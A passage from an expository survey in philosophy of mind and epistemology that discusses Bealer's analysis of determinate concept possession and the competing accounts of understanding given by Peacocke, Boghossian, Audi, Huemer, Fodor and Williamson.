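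Many concepts do not need the weaker condition. A proposition is semantically stable if its only possible counterpart is itself, and there is a similar notion for concepts and terms. For example, the word that people on Twin Earth use for their liquid doesn't mean water, but their word for addition means addition. Bealer holds that most of the central concepts of logic, mathematics and philosophy are semantically stable, and in 1999 he lists "set", "know", "cause" and "good" among the examples. He says that for a semantically stable identity, the weaker condition implies the stronger one, because if the identity has a true counterpart, the identity itself is true. This assumes that an ideal thinker could also work out that the proposition has no counterpart but itself. Bealer promises a priori answers only where the concepts are stable, so the list matters a great deal, but he does not argue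 there for each item on it.

Weakening completeness creates a new problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell beeches from elms. Someone like him may know what sort of thing each tree is, and so meet every condition so far. But he doesn't fully understand the two concepts, because without experts to rely on he could not begin to study the trees scientifically. He needs more true beliefs about the trees. Intuition can't help him, since no one can tell by reflection alone whether a particular tree is a beech.

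Bealer sees no way to specify which beliefs would be enough, since many different sets of them might do. He considers instead what happens when the man keeps learning truths about beeches and elms, a process he calls truth-absorption. Eventually the man will stop understanding the concepts in his old, deficient way and start understanding them fully. Someone who already understands them fully can go on learning without this change. Bealer therefore also requires that, for any true proposition a thinker could believe, it be possible for her to believe it while still understanding it in the same mode. Burge's patient clearly fails this test, because he can't accept that arthritis occurs only in joints and still misunderstand arthritis as he did before.

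Taken literally, the new condition applies to truths one at a time, and a single fact about elms is unlikely to change how the man understands the concept. The condition must therefore rely on very long truths, such as the conjunction of everything in a good book about the two trees.

### The three properties

After these repairs, determinateness is the mode *m* of understanding such that, necessarily, for every thinker *x* and every proposition *p* that *x* understands in mode *m*, three conditions hold. In a slightly simplified version of Bealer's symbols, with ◇ for "it is possible that", they are:

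- (a) Correctness: ◇(*x* ⊢ₘ *p*) → *p*. If *x* could settle with a priori stability that *p* is true, then *p* is true.
- (b.i) Categorial completeness, for property-identities and their denials: *p* → ◇(*x* ⊢ₘ *p* has a true counterpart). If *p* is true, then *x* could settle with a priori stability that some counterpart of *p* is true.
- (b.ii) Noncategorial completeness, for propositions that *x* could believe: *p* → ◇(*x* believes *p* in mode *m*). If *p* is true, then *x* could believe it while still understanding it in mode *m*.

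In each case, an epistemic counterpart may replace *x*. Someone determinately possesses a concept if and only if she determinately understands some proposition that contains it. Several modes of understanding might meet all three conditions, perhaps including a special way of understanding things through direct acquaintance with them. Determinateness would then be the genus to which these modes belong. Bealer includes this refinement in the formula in 1998 and in a footnote in 1999.

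Suppose that being a multigon is simply being a closed, straight-sided plane figure. Correctness then rules out the woman settling permanently on the answer that multigons must have five or more sides. She might give that answer in a careless moment, but she could not keep giving it through every improvement in her thinking. Categorial completeness requires that she could settle on the right answer. Because the concept is geometrical and presumably semantically stable, she must be able to settle the identity itself and not just the existence of a true counterpart. When she considers a triangle, it seems to her that it can be a multigon, which eliminates the answer about five sides. To establish the rest of the definition, she also has to consider figures with curved sides or gaps and find the theory that best fits all her verdicts. Noncategorial completeness requires that she could learn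 any number of further truths, such as that her neighbour has a multigon painted on his gate, and still understand "multigon" in the same way.

A woman whose understanding of the word had a permanent gap about triangles would not meet these conditions. However intelligent she became, she would have no settled answer about whether the word applied to triangles as long as she understood it that way, so her mode of understanding would lack categorial completeness. If a woman's misunderstanding led her to settle permanently on the view that the word required five or more sides, her mode of understanding would lack correctness.

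This is Bealer's answer to Benacerraf. Correctness explains why intuitions about numbers are reliable, and completeness explains how far they reach. Bealer hopes to solve in the same way a puzzle about rules that he credits to Wittgenstein and Kripke. If someone who has only added smaller numbers comes to 1000 + 2, what makes 1002 the right answer? He replies that if she understands the question and is thinking well enough, she must have intuitions that bear on it, and those intuitions, once she has organized them, will settle it correctly. This explains how her understanding guides her to the answer, but not why she meant addition instead of some other rule that fits all her earlier sums. The multigon example assumes an answer to the same question.

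This tie differs from the one in the definition of a basic source in at least two ways, so Berker was right to doubt that they are the same. The definition requires a single level of cognitive conditions at which a thinker's theory is right about most of her intuitions, whereas the analysis of possession allows a different level for each proposition. If better thinkers keep having intuitions about harder questions, every question could have a level at which its answer becomes stable, yet there might be no level at which most of a thinker's answers are stable. The definition also covers all of her intuitions, including those about concepts she possesses only nominally. Bealer therefore also has to assume that some level is high enough for most of the intuitions a thinker would have there, and that she fully understands most of what those intuitions are about.

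### Kim's objection and Mary

Jaegwon Kim, David Sosa and Eleonora Orlando criticized the analysis in a symposium on the 1998 paper. Kim found the general approach plausible and agreed that a person's responses to questions about a concept's identity determine whether she possesses it. But he took Bealer to require that anyone who possesses a concept have, for every other concept, an intuition about whether the two are identical. Nobody could meet that condition, since there are always concepts a person has never encountered.

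In *Concept Possession*, Bealer replies that Kim has made a "scope error". For each identity, the analysis requires only that if a thinker already understands the whole proposition determinately, she or a counterpart could settle it, perhaps after her intelligence improves or she learns new concepts. It doesn't require her to have an intuition about every identity. The woman with the multigons can therefore possess her concept fully even if she knows nothing about topology, because the requirement doesn't cover identities stated in topological terms until she understands them. Bealer adds that many of his critics treat correctness and completeness as properties of one person's grasp of one concept, when they are properties of a mode of understanding.

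This reply succeeds for the final definition. Kim's reading better fits the first general definition in the 1998 paper, which said that a possessor would have intuitions implying every true test identity. Bealer's later restriction to propositions that the thinker already understands in the relevant mode removes that requirement.

Sosa suggests that someone like Mary, Frank Jackson's character who knows all about the science of colour but has never seen red, might understand the concept of what it is like to see red in a way that has all three of Bealer's properties, and still not understand it fully. Bealer replies with the test proposition that what it is like to experience red is like *this*, where "this" refers to the experience itself. As long as Mary understands the proposition only in her limited way, she can't settle it with a priori stability, so her way of understanding lacks categorial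 completeness. If instead she wrongly believed that seeing red was like seeing blue, she would settle on false answers, and her way of understanding would lack correctness.

This reply has a gap. The analysis tests Mary only on propositions that she understands in her limited way, and she may not be able to understand this one at all, since she has never had the experience that "this" picks out. Bealer needs her to have at least a nominal grasp of it, which may be an easy requirement to meet. If a friend looking at a tomato told her "it's like this", Mary could presumably believe what he said without knowing what the experience was like.

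Mary's case is compatible with the chromic example, in which a woman fully understands a colour concept without having seen grey. When this woman sees grey, she applies the concept without any change in her understanding of it, whereas seeing red changes Mary's understanding of the concept of seeing red.

Sosa also gave an example from basketball. Bealer replied that a coach who is too uncoordinated to run a fast break can still know exactly what a fast break is, so a lack of physical skill does not always mean a lack of understanding.

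### Beliefs learned by rote

All three critics also asked why the analysis needs intuition as well as belief. Bealer had partly answered them in the 1998 paper, where he considers whether truth-absorption makes categorial completeness unnecessary. He says we would certainly not credit someone with a full understanding of water if he could learn any number of truths about it but could never have the right intuitions about Twin Earth, however well he was thinking. If such a person is possible, the definition needs both conditions. If not, the condition on intuitions is redundant but harmless.

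Bealer suspects that someone could have true beliefs about a subject but incomplete or wrong intuitions about it, because he might learn truths by rote from texts he trusts without those truths ever affecting his intuitions. Suppose a man has memorized a philosophy textbook and believes, on its authority, that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. When he imagines the planet, he has no intuition either way, or it seems to him that the liquid is water. His beliefs are true, but his intuitions about what water is remain incomplete or wrong. Belief and intuition also differ over the naive truth schema.

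The man with the textbook lacks the concept of water only if no improvement in his thinking would correct his intuitions without changing how he understands water. A slow thinker whose intuitions would be correct if he were more intelligent, without any change in how he understood water, would count as possessing the concept.

Bealer holds that true beliefs, even ones taken from a trusted informant, can cure a man's ignorance of beeches and elms, while rote beliefs can leave his misunderstanding of water uncorrected. He explains that no one could tell by intuition whether a tree is a beech or an elm, so only beliefs could make the difference between understanding those concepts fully and understanding them partly. Where intuitions are possible, they take priority over beliefs. This clearly separates the two cases, although someone who had memorized a botany book without being able to use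 it would still be an odd example of full understanding.

Bealer's direct reply to the critics is more cautious. He says an analysis based only on belief would have to borrow his other devices, such as a priori stability, to avoid easy counterexamples. He also allows that a notion can have two correct analyses, so a successful belief-based analysis would not refute his own. He prefers his because intuition so often guides belief, as in his example of the students and the planets. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Tomberlin'*, the reply shows that an analysis "cannot invoke belief alone". The reply's arguments support only the weaker claim that the analysis with intuition is preferable.

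The case of the rote learner is a better argument for the stronger claim. If the only test were whether someone could hold true beliefs about water, he would count as understanding the concept fully. The critics could count only the beliefs he would form by thinking for himself, not those he takes from other people. Bealer would reply that these are the beliefs the learner would base on intuitions. Kim, who is willing to treat some intuitions as inclinations to believe, could accept this but deny that such intuitions add anything to belief.

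Berker raises a related doubt about whether we have intuitions, in Bealer's demanding sense, about ordinary concepts such as *fireman* or *tractor*. Most people would say without hesitation that a toy tractor is not a real one, but they may not notice any separate experience of this seeming necessarily true. Bealer can answer that the analysis requires only possible intuitions, perhaps under much better conditions. But then we can't tell whether someone fully understands the concept of a tractor just by observing how she uses the word.

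## Views that ask less of understanding

Bealer holds that anyone who fully understands a concept must in principle be able to settle every test identity they understand in mathematics, including some that took proofs to establish. Christopher Peacocke, Paul Boghossian, Robert Audi and Michael Huemer also think that understanding helps to explain how people know things without observation, but each thinks that less understanding, or a different kind, is enough. Peacocke uses understanding to say what a concept is, Boghossian and Audi use it to explain why some beliefs are justified, and Huemer uses it to explain why intuitions are reliable.

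### Peacocke's possession conditions

Peacocke starts from the principle that there is nothing more to a concept than what a correct account of grasping it determines. Jerry Fodor quotes this principle in *Unpacking a dog*, his review for the London Review of Books, and points out that some readings make it trivial, such as the reading that the concept of a dog is the one people have when they have the concept of a dog. Peacocke therefore has to say what having a particular concept consists in, and he calls such a statement a possession condition.

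The standard example is the possession condition for the concept expressed by "and", which Boghossian (2020) quotes in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*. A thinker must find the step from two claims to their conjunction compelling, and also the steps from the conjunction to each claim. She must do so because of the steps' form, and "primitively", which means that she does not infer them from anything else and can have the concept without treating their correctness as answerable to anything else. She does not need to know the many other truths about conjunction that a logician knows. For Peacocke, then, a thinker understands enough if she meets the possession condition, and a child can meet this one.

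Few concepts come with such simple steps. For harder ones, Peacocke introduced implicit conceptions, which are mental states whose content guides a thinker's judgements about cases, although she may be unable to put that content into words. Toribio (1998), in *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions*, places the idea in a rationalist tradition concerned with the nature of understanding, and says its purpose is to make rational behaviour intelligible. Newton is a natural example, since something must have guided his correct judgements about limits. Greenberg treats him as thinking with a concept he had not mastered. With implicit conceptions, one can say instead that he had mastered the concept but could not put its content into words.

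Peacocke takes a similar approach to the concept of possibility. As Wright (2001) explains his account in *On Knowing What is Necessary*, there could be a skyscraper with 500 floors because some admissible way of assigning things to the concepts in the thought "There is a skyscraper with 500 floors" makes that thought true. Peacocke thinks ordinary people who judge that such a building is possible implicitly know the principles that determine which assignments are admissible, even if they have never heard of an assignment.

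His later work gives truth a larger role. According to the review of *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that truth and reference must help explain what it is to grasp a concept. He now distinguishes concepts by the rules that determine their reference, and he still appeals to implicit conceptions. The change helps with a weakness in the earlier account, since a step can be compelling without being correct.

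Bealer objects that models of this kind demand too much, because the woman in his chromic example would need implicit knowledge about grey before she could think about it.

Peacocke has a good reply to this example, because an implicit conception can contain a general condition instead of a list of shades. For instance, "any colour except black and white" includes grey and "any colour with a hue" excludes it, though neither condition mentions grey. The woman would then need the new experience only to apply a condition she already had.

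The reply works less well for the tribe in Bealer's earlier paper. Its members use the logician's notation but lack the ideas they would need to ask which of its two readings is correct. Both readings are true in the same situations, so no condition for sorting situations could separate them. Bealer considers whether the difference could lie in unconscious mental processing. He says that counterexamples are easy to construct but gives none there.

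Peacocke requires the thinker to have the right dispositions or information now, though often not much of it. Bealer requires much less of the thinker's present abilities, but adds that she or a counterpart could do far more in better conditions.

Bealer also objects on practical grounds that some theories of concept possession have to answer a philosophical question about a concept before they can say what possessing it involves. To write a possession condition for knowledge, for example, one might first have to find out what knowledge is, which philosophers have long been trying to do. Bealer avoids the problem by referring to whatever process would settle the question. Peacocke can use implicit conceptions to avoid it in a similar way, by referring to whatever content guides people's judgements about knowledge before anyone has spelled it out.

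Burge's patient is a more serious difficulty for Peacocke. If having the concept of arthritis just is meeting its possession condition, and that condition excludes arthritis in the thigh, then the patient does not have the concept at all. Peacocke could say that the condition describes only full possession, and that we attribute beliefs about arthritis to the patient for some other reason, such as his willingness to defer to doctors. But Peacocke would then also need an account of the weaker kind of possession, which the condition for full possession does not supply.

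### Boghossian's epistemic analyticity

A possession condition specifies which steps a thinker must find compelling, but not whether she is justified in taking them. Boghossian tried to explain that justification. *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023) describes his project as an attempt to rehabilitate one version of the idea of analytic truth, after Quine had attacked the whole idea. *Analytic* truths are, roughly, those that hold because of meaning, such as "All squares have four sides".

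In *Postscript*, Boghossian calls a sentence epistemically analytic if and only if a person can justifiably believe it merely by understanding its meaning, without any contribution from sensory experience. He does not think meaning alone makes such a sentence true. Facts about squares make "All squares have four sides" true, and understanding the sentence explains only how someone can be justified in believing it.

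Boghossian distinguishes two ways in which understanding a sentence could be connected to accepting it. On a "Constitutive" account, a disposition to accept the sentence is part of understanding it, as in Peacocke's condition for "and". Timothy Williamson denies that understanding ever requires such a disposition. On a "Basis" account, understanding is separate from this disposition and gives the thinker grounds for accepting the sentence. Boghossian's best example is the claim that all quadrilaterals have four interior angles. People usually understand a quadrilateral as a closed figure made of four line segments joined end to end. Angles aren't part of this description, but anyone who grasps it can work out that there are four. Ordinary understanding is enough here, whether or not the thinker could settle harder questions about quadrilaterals if she were more intelligent.

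Boghossian himself came to doubt both accounts. An inference can be part of a concept without being justified, which is a problem for the Constitutive account. Michael Dummett's example is a term of abuse for people of a certain nationality. Nobody can fully grasp the term without being ready to infer that those people are cruel, but this readiness does not justify the inference. Boghossian once proposed a restricted principle to separate the good cases from the bad, but critics found problems with it. He turned decisively against the account because a thinker can't generally tell by introspection which of her dispositions make up her concepts, so her justification would be hidden from her. As he more or less admits, this objection does not affect reliabilists, who do not require people to have access to what justifies them.

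The Basis account has to explain how understanding can be a ground for anything. Seeing a cat on a mat can support a belief because the experience presents the world as being a certain way, but understanding a sentence doesn't seem to do that. The clearest exception is deduction from an explicit definition, but people rarely understand words through definitions. Boghossian allows that imagination can sometimes help. In an example he takes from Elijah Chudnoff, a thinker pictures two circles of different sizes, moves them around and realizes that they can cross at no more than two points.

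In other cases there seems to be nothing to work out. It simply strikes people that the driver among the poodles lacks knowledge, and they can't derive this from the only definition of knowledge most of them know, which implies that the driver has it. Boghossian had hoped to explain a priori justification without appealing to intuition, but he now thinks intuition is needed in these cases, which brings him closer to Bealer.

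He also thinks that understanding alone can't explain how we know that nothing is red and green all over. A person can have the concept of red without the concept of green, so the knowledge isn't contained in either concept, and he thinks having both is no more than having each. This last step needs more argument, because two premises can support a conclusion that neither supports alone, and perhaps two concepts can as well. His argument about moral claims does not depend on this step.

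### Audi's adequate understanding

Older definitions of self-evidence tied understanding to assent. John Locke wrote that whoever understands the terms of a self-evident proposition assents to it. Audi requires justification rather than assent. On his definition, which Bedke quotes in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a self-evident proposition is a truth such that anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it, and knows it if she believes it on the basis of that understanding.

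One of Audi's examples of a self-evident proposition is that a grandmother can give birth to her grandchild. It may not seem true at first, but a little thought shows that a woman could carry a child for her daughter, and no further evidence is needed. Self-evident propositions therefore need not be obvious. They need not be believed either, because a person can have a justification without using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* gives the example of a woman who knows that her only pets are two cats. She has excellent grounds for believing that she has no pet hippopotamus, though she has probably never thought about it.

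Audi's definition guarantees that nobody who relies on self-evidence will be mistaken, but only because it counts nothing false as self-evident. Bealer wants to explain why understanding leads to truth, which Audi's definition does not do.

Audi's view also leaves open how much understanding is "adequate". The same encyclopedia entry describes someone who believes a mathematical proposition only because her teacher told her so. After thinking through some examples, she "gets it" and sees for herself that it is true. She presumably understood the proposition before that, since she believed it, so understanding alone does not seem to have justified her. Audi could reply that her understanding only became adequate when she got it. But if the only sign of this is that she is now justified, he has defined adequate understanding as whatever understanding justifies belief, and saying that it justifies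 belief explains nothing.

A better reply is to describe adequate understanding without mentioning justification. Audi says that it involves more than getting the general sense of a proposition. A person must also be able to apply the proposition to a suitable range of cases, see some of what follows from it and distinguish it from similar propositions. A teacher could test these abilities, so they answer the complaint that "adequate" is undefined, but it is still unclear why having them should justify belief. Someone might have all of them for the proposition that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes without thereby being justified in believing it.

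According to Bedke, Audi proposed in 2019 that adequate understanding is a kind of direct apprehension of what makes a proposition true, particularly the relevant concepts and relations, and that it tends to produce an intuition. This would account for the student's change, but "apprehension" needs explaining as much as "grasping" did. Robert Cowan has described a view of this kind on which the thinker's relation to concepts resembles perception. Kaspar (2022) replies in *Rossian Intuitionism without Self-Evidence?* that Audi never says this, but quotes a passage in which Audi does say that understanding abstract things partly consists in "some kind of contact with them". Without an account of this contact, the proposal is open to the same suspicion of mystery as Gödel's comparison of mathematical intuition with perception.

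The encyclopedia entry rightly points out that lacking an explanation of how something happens is not a decisive reason to think that it doesn't. But the missing explanation matters more in ethics than elsewhere. The proposition about grandmothers may well be analytic, which would help to explain why understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Audi mainly wants to defend the principles of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties, including duties to keep promises and to avoid harming others. Ross called them prima facie duties because other duties can outweigh them. His principles do not look analytic, so something else has to explain why understanding them would justify believing them.

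Bedke quotes McGrath's counterexample to the idea that obvious moral claims are self-evident: someone could understand perfectly the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke and still not be justified in believing it. This counterexample does little to undermine Ross's principles because, unlike his principle about promises, the claim about smoking depends on medical facts.

In *Moral Knowledge Without Justification?*, Schwind (2014) concludes that Audi's account fails. He treats the origin of moral judgements separately from their justification, and thinks the judgements come from an unconscious system of rules like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Such rules resemble Peacocke's implicit conceptions. If Schwind is right, the rules could explain why people judge as they do without showing that anyone is justified in doing so.

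### Huemer's adequate grasp

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) treats intuitions as intellectual appearances that come before reasoning. He holds that it is reasonable to trust appearances, whether of a glass on the table or of a moral principle, unless there is a reason to doubt them. How things seem to a person can therefore justify her beliefs even if she has not first shown that she understands anything especially well. Cowan (2012), in *Intuition, Perception and Emotion*, argues that defenders of this approach cannot rely on a general principle about appearances to support their ethics, and still have to show why substantive ethical intuitions justify beliefs.

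Huemer's second question is why intuitions should be reliable, and his answer involves understanding. In his book *Ethical Intuitionism* he says that a person who adequately grasps a universal has reliable intuitions about it. Universals are features that many things can share, such as being red or being a promise. This view is appealing for the proposition that 2 is less than 3. If the proposition seemed false to someone however carefully she thought about it, she would hardly count as grasping the two numbers and the relation between them. Huemer's explanation is close to Bealer's, but it does not require that her intuitions could settle every question about the numbers. *Revisionary Intuitionism* is more tentative, and says only that the best explanation perhaps involves our grasp of abstract objects.

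Here too, "adequate" must not just mean "good enough for reliable intuitions". Requiring a clear, consistent and definite idea of the universal would not ensure reliability, because someone could meet this requirement while wrongly thinking that a contract must be in writing. Huemer could reply that this person grasps a different universal, that of a written contract. That would preserve the link between grasp and reliability, but it would also imply that people with clear but mistaken ideas of contracts were never thinking about contracts, which Burge's cases make hard to accept.

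The intuition must also come from an adequate grasp of the concept. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes dry, but not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief. Peter Unger argues that such intuitions partly reflect how conspicuous the suffering is, which most people agree is morally irrelevant. Yet the people who have these intuitions presumably understand suffering and obligation as well as anyone does. Huemer accepts that culture and evolution have also distorted many moral intuitions, and recommends giving less weight to the kinds most open to bias. The trustworthiness of a person's intuitions therefore depends only partly on how well she understands the concepts involved.

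### A promise to help a friend move

Suppose a consequentialist, who believes that the right action is always the one with the best results, has promised to help a friend move house. She finds that she could do slightly more good by spending the day on something else. She considers and rejects the proposition that a promise gives a reason to keep it, even when other reasons outweigh that reason.

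Peacocke's approach applies if the concept of a moral reason includes this proposition. Kaspar explains that Cowan has proposed such a view, on which anyone who has the concept also has an implicit conception of it that contains Ross's principles. The woman would have to show a tacit commitment to the principle in how she judges particular cases, for instance by treating her promise as counting against staying away. She would not have to state the principle or accept it when someone else stated it. To come to know it, she might have to start from cases like her friend's, which is how Ross thought people come to see that his principles are true.

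Boghossian asks whether understanding the sentence could justify her in believing it, and he thinks that for moral claims it could not. If someone says that according to his concept of good, the good always involves maximizing happiness, we can sensibly ask whether that is the correct concept of good. If he says that his concept of a square requires four sides, it makes no sense to ask whether that is the correct concept of a square. The woman could likewise ask whether a concept of a reason that includes promises is the correct one. If we defined a promise as an undertaking that creates a reason, the sentence would follow from the definition, but she could still ask whether what she said to her friend was a promise in that sense. Boghossian concludes that moral knowledge needs something besides understanding, and suspects that it is intuition.

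Audi's view requires only that she adequately understand the proposition. If she does, and the proposition is self-evident, then she is justified in believing it even though she doesn't. Her justification is like the other woman's grounds for thinking that she has no hippopotamus, except that here she has considered the proposition and rejected it.

The wording also matters for Audi's view. Bedke treats "there is a prima facie duty to keep promises" and "having promised is a moral reason" as two ways of putting the same idea. Kaspar, who defends the self-evidence of Ross's principles, finds it clearly evident that keeping promises is prima facie right, but not even close to evident that there is always a moral reason to keep them. Anyone applying Audi's test has to decide which of these propositions the woman must understand, and whether understanding one is enough for the other.

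On Huemer's view, she has some justification for the proposition if it seems true to her in spite of her theory, as the truth schema still seems true to people who know about the Liar paradox. That intuition is probably accurate if it comes from an adequate grasp of what promises and reasons are. If the proposition does not seem true to her at all, she has no intuition to rely on, although on Audi's view she could still be justified in believing it.

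## The view that understanding guarantees no assent

A consequentialist who denies that promises give reasons can still think about promises and reasons. Jerry Fodor holds that being able to think about them is all it takes to have the concepts. Timothy Williamson argues that a person can understand any sentence perfectly well and still reject it, even one as trivial as "Every vixen is a vixen".

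### Thinking about things as such

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor attacks the assumption that having a concept consists in knowing something or knowing how to do something. He finds this assumption in almost all English-language philosophy of mind of the twentieth century. In the simplest version, a person has the concept of a tree only if she can tell trees from other things, or accepts some of the inferences that thoughts about trees allow, such as the inference that an old woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. Peacocke's possession condition for "and" is of this kind.

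Fodor instead holds that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs as such. He needs the words "as such" because someone can think about dogs without having the concept. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person who wonders what Granny's favourite animals eat is thinking about dogs, but not as dogs. McGinn's *Fodor on Concept Possession* quotes a passage in which Fodor applies the same account to tables, prime numbers and all concepts of that general kind. It seems to follow that someone could have the concept of a prime number without being able to say whether seven is one.

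On Fodor's account, nominal possession is almost the only kind. Burge's patient is thinking about arthritis as such when he worries that it has spread to his thigh, so he has the concept. Fodor recognizes no further category of full possession that the patient could lack.

Fodor gives three arguments against the older assumption. If having a concept requires accepting certain inferences, someone has to say which ones. Requiring all of them would mean that no two people ever shared a concept, since everyone has some eccentric beliefs about almost everything. Requiring only some calls for a principle for choosing them. The obvious choice is the analytic ones, but Fodor thinks nobody has explained what would make an inference analytic. This argument is more convincing for "tree" than for "and", where a few simple inferences stand out.

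His second argument is about how concepts combine. Anyone who can think about blue things and about things that fly at night can also think about blue things that fly at night, presumably because the complex concept is built from the simpler ones. Abilities to recognize things don't always combine in this way. Having a concept could only require recognizing good examples in favourable conditions, since nobody can identify a dog that died long ago and left no trace. But daylight is best for recognizing blue things and night is best for recognizing night-fliers, so someone could be good at both and hopeless at recognizing Fodor's invented "Night-Flying Bluebird".

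The third argument is that such conditions are circular. Peacocke says that a thinker who has the concept of conjunction finds certain inferential steps compelling because of their form. Fodor asks whether this means logical or grammatical form. If it means logical form, the thinker has to recognize the premise as a conjunction, which requires already having the concept. If it means grammatical form, she is responding to the wrong thing, because grammar alone doesn't make an inference valid. Peacocke could reply that the form need only cause her to find the steps compelling, whether or not she recognizes it. But then someone might count as having the concept just because a reflex or a rare disease made her accept a conjunction whenever she accepted both its parts.

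Fodor's own account avoids these problems partly by explaining very little. Thinking about dogs "as such" seems to mean thinking about them using the concept of a dog, so the account is open to the same charge of triviality he raised against one reading of Peacocke's principle. He is inclined to add that the meaning of a concept is simply what it refers to, but says he has not shown this.

His arguments are weaker against Bealer than against Peacocke. Bealer agrees that the patient has the concept of arthritis, and he requires good intuitions only for full possession. The argument about combining concepts is also much weaker against conditions like Bealer's, which concern the quality of a person's thinking rather than the lighting. Being intelligent and attentive enough to think well about colours does not make anyone worse at thinking about birds. A thinker's a priori stable answer also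 stays the same through every further improvement in their thinking, so a thinker who improved enough to settle one question about colours and another about birds would keep both answers.

### Peter and Stephen

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues against what he calls understanding-assent links. One such link says that, necessarily, whoever understands the sentence "Every vixen is a female fox" assents to it. The corresponding link for thought says that, necessarily, whoever grasps the thought that every vixen is a female fox assents to it. "Assent" here means belief, since a person may believe the sentence but be too embarrassed to say something so obvious.

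Wikforss (2010), in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, traces the appeal of understanding-assent links to a reply that Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson made to Quine in 1956. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types. We wouldn't believe him, but we might change our minds if the child explained the theory. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists he means it literally, Grice and Strawson think we should conclude that he doesn't understand one of his words. Williamson answers that the man may just have a foolish theory, for example that pollution in the local water slows people's development.

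Williamson then imagines two speakers who do not accept a sentence that looks even harder to reject, "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F. Traditional logic treated such sentences in much the same way, though modern logic does not. After spending a lot of time on the internet, Peter has also come to believe that there are no vixens. Given these two beliefs, he is right to conclude that "Every vixen is a vixen" is not true.

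Stephen has ordinary beliefs about foxes, but he thinks that "vixen" is a vague word and that sentences applying a vague word to a borderline case are neither true nor false. So if a remote female ancestor of modern foxes was neither clearly a fox nor clearly something else, he thinks "it is a vixen" is neither true nor false of that animal. On a standard logic for such gaps, "if it is a vixen, then it is a vixen" is also neither true nor false. "Every vixen is a vixen" covers this animal too, so Stephen does not accept it, although he doesn't think it is false.

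Both men seem to understand English. Peter can explain what a vixen would be if any existed, and he can follow a story about one. Stephen picks out clear cases as well as anyone. Both can give reasons for their views, and another logician would respond by arguing about existence or vagueness rather than by explaining what the words mean. If Peter came to believe again that vixens exist, he would accept the sentence at once, without learning the meaning of any word.

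Williamson also gives a real example, the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published what he took to be counterexamples to *modus ponens*, the rule that from "if P then Q" and P, one may infer Q. Before the 1980 American presidential election, Ronald Reagan was far ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. People had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe the conclusion, that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. Many philosophers think McGee is wrong about the rule, but it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand "if".

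Williamson then extends the argument from sentences to thoughts. If Peter understands the sentence in its ordinary sense, he is considering the thought it ordinarily expresses and rejecting it. Williamson suggests that having any attitude towards a thought is enough to grasp it, and rejection is an attitude. So Peter grasps the thought that every vixen is a vixen without assenting to it.

One could block this step by saying that Peter's words have changed their meaning. Quine thought that a logician who denies a basic law of logic has changed the subject. This is fairly plausible for Peter, because we could translate his "every F is a G" as "there are Fs, and all of them are Gs". He would then be wrong only about whether vixens exist. But Peter thinks he is using the same English word as everyone else, and that other people are wrong about its logic. Williamson points out that a person can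 have a wrong theory of a word's meaning without using the word in a private sense. McGee's case is harder to treat as a change of subject, because his "if" has no equally simple translation and his examples are meant to persuade people who use the word as they always have.

### Competence without a required belief

Some people do fail to understand some words, so Williamson needs an account of competence that doesn't require any particular belief. He takes from Quine the idea that the standing of a belief depends on its place in the believer's whole system of beliefs. Peter's unorthodox view about one sentence therefore matters less because he is orthodox about so many others. Williamson takes from Burge and Putnam the idea that meaning depends partly on the community. Speakers can use a word in different ways as long as their uses are connected closely enough to form a shared practice,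 and anyone who takes a full part in that practice fully understands the word. A person fails to understand it if she has had no contact with the practice, or too little to join in fluently.

Williamson thinks this arrangement is also good for inquiry. An innovative thinker may one day have intelligible reasons for doubting a sentence that now seems to express a conceptual truth. If understanding the sentence required accepting it, the language would rule out that doubt regardless of the reasons for it.

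Wikforss objects that understanding can't consist in contact with a community. Williamson accepts that two people who have never had any connection can share a concept, and Bealer's woman with the private word "multigon" has no community of users. Contact isn't enough either, unless it includes successful communication, which already requires understanding. Requiring the community to speak the same language doesn't help, because two groups can use the same words with different meanings, and Williamson has not said what would make their meanings the same.

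These objections show that his account of competence is incomplete, but not that Peter is incompetent, since we can often tell that someone understands a word even if we have no theory of understanding.

### Is the dissenter really competent?

Defenders of the links can say that Peter and Stephen understand the sentence only in part, much as Burge says of his patient, and that only full understanding requires assent. Williamson replies that Burge's distinction applies to ordinary people who would defer to experts, whereas his own dissenters are experts. McGee, for example, publishes on conditionals in leading journals and defers to nobody about "if". Williamson adds that we would have no better reason to deny full understanding to ordinary speakers who gave the same answers.

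Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, argue that even experts may understand their own concepts incompletely. They note that Williamson recommends studying the semantics of words such as "if" to settle difficult philosophical questions, including ones that are not about words, and that he says this work gives philosophers a sharper view of their subject. Rattan and Wikforss think it does so partly by improving philosophers' understanding of the thoughts they were already having, which would mean that their understanding was incomplete before.

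This is a good description of what happened with Newton's concept of a limit, but it is less useful as a reply about Peter. On this account, people who accept "Every vixen is a vixen" may also understand "every" incompletely, and may accept the sentence because their teachers did. To show that Peter's refusal in particular comes from incomplete understanding, one first has to show that he is wrong about the logic of "every", and why. In her earlier paper, Wikforss agreed with Williamson that a single disagreement with the community is not a sign of incomplete understanding.

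Another reply treats the refusal as a performance error. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence from her performance on a particular occasion, which may suffer because she is tired or distracted. The philosopher Matti Eklund has suggested that two people who disagree about a law of logic both have the dispositions that make up competence, but something blocks one person's disposition. Peter would then be disposed to accept the sentence, but his theories would block that disposition.

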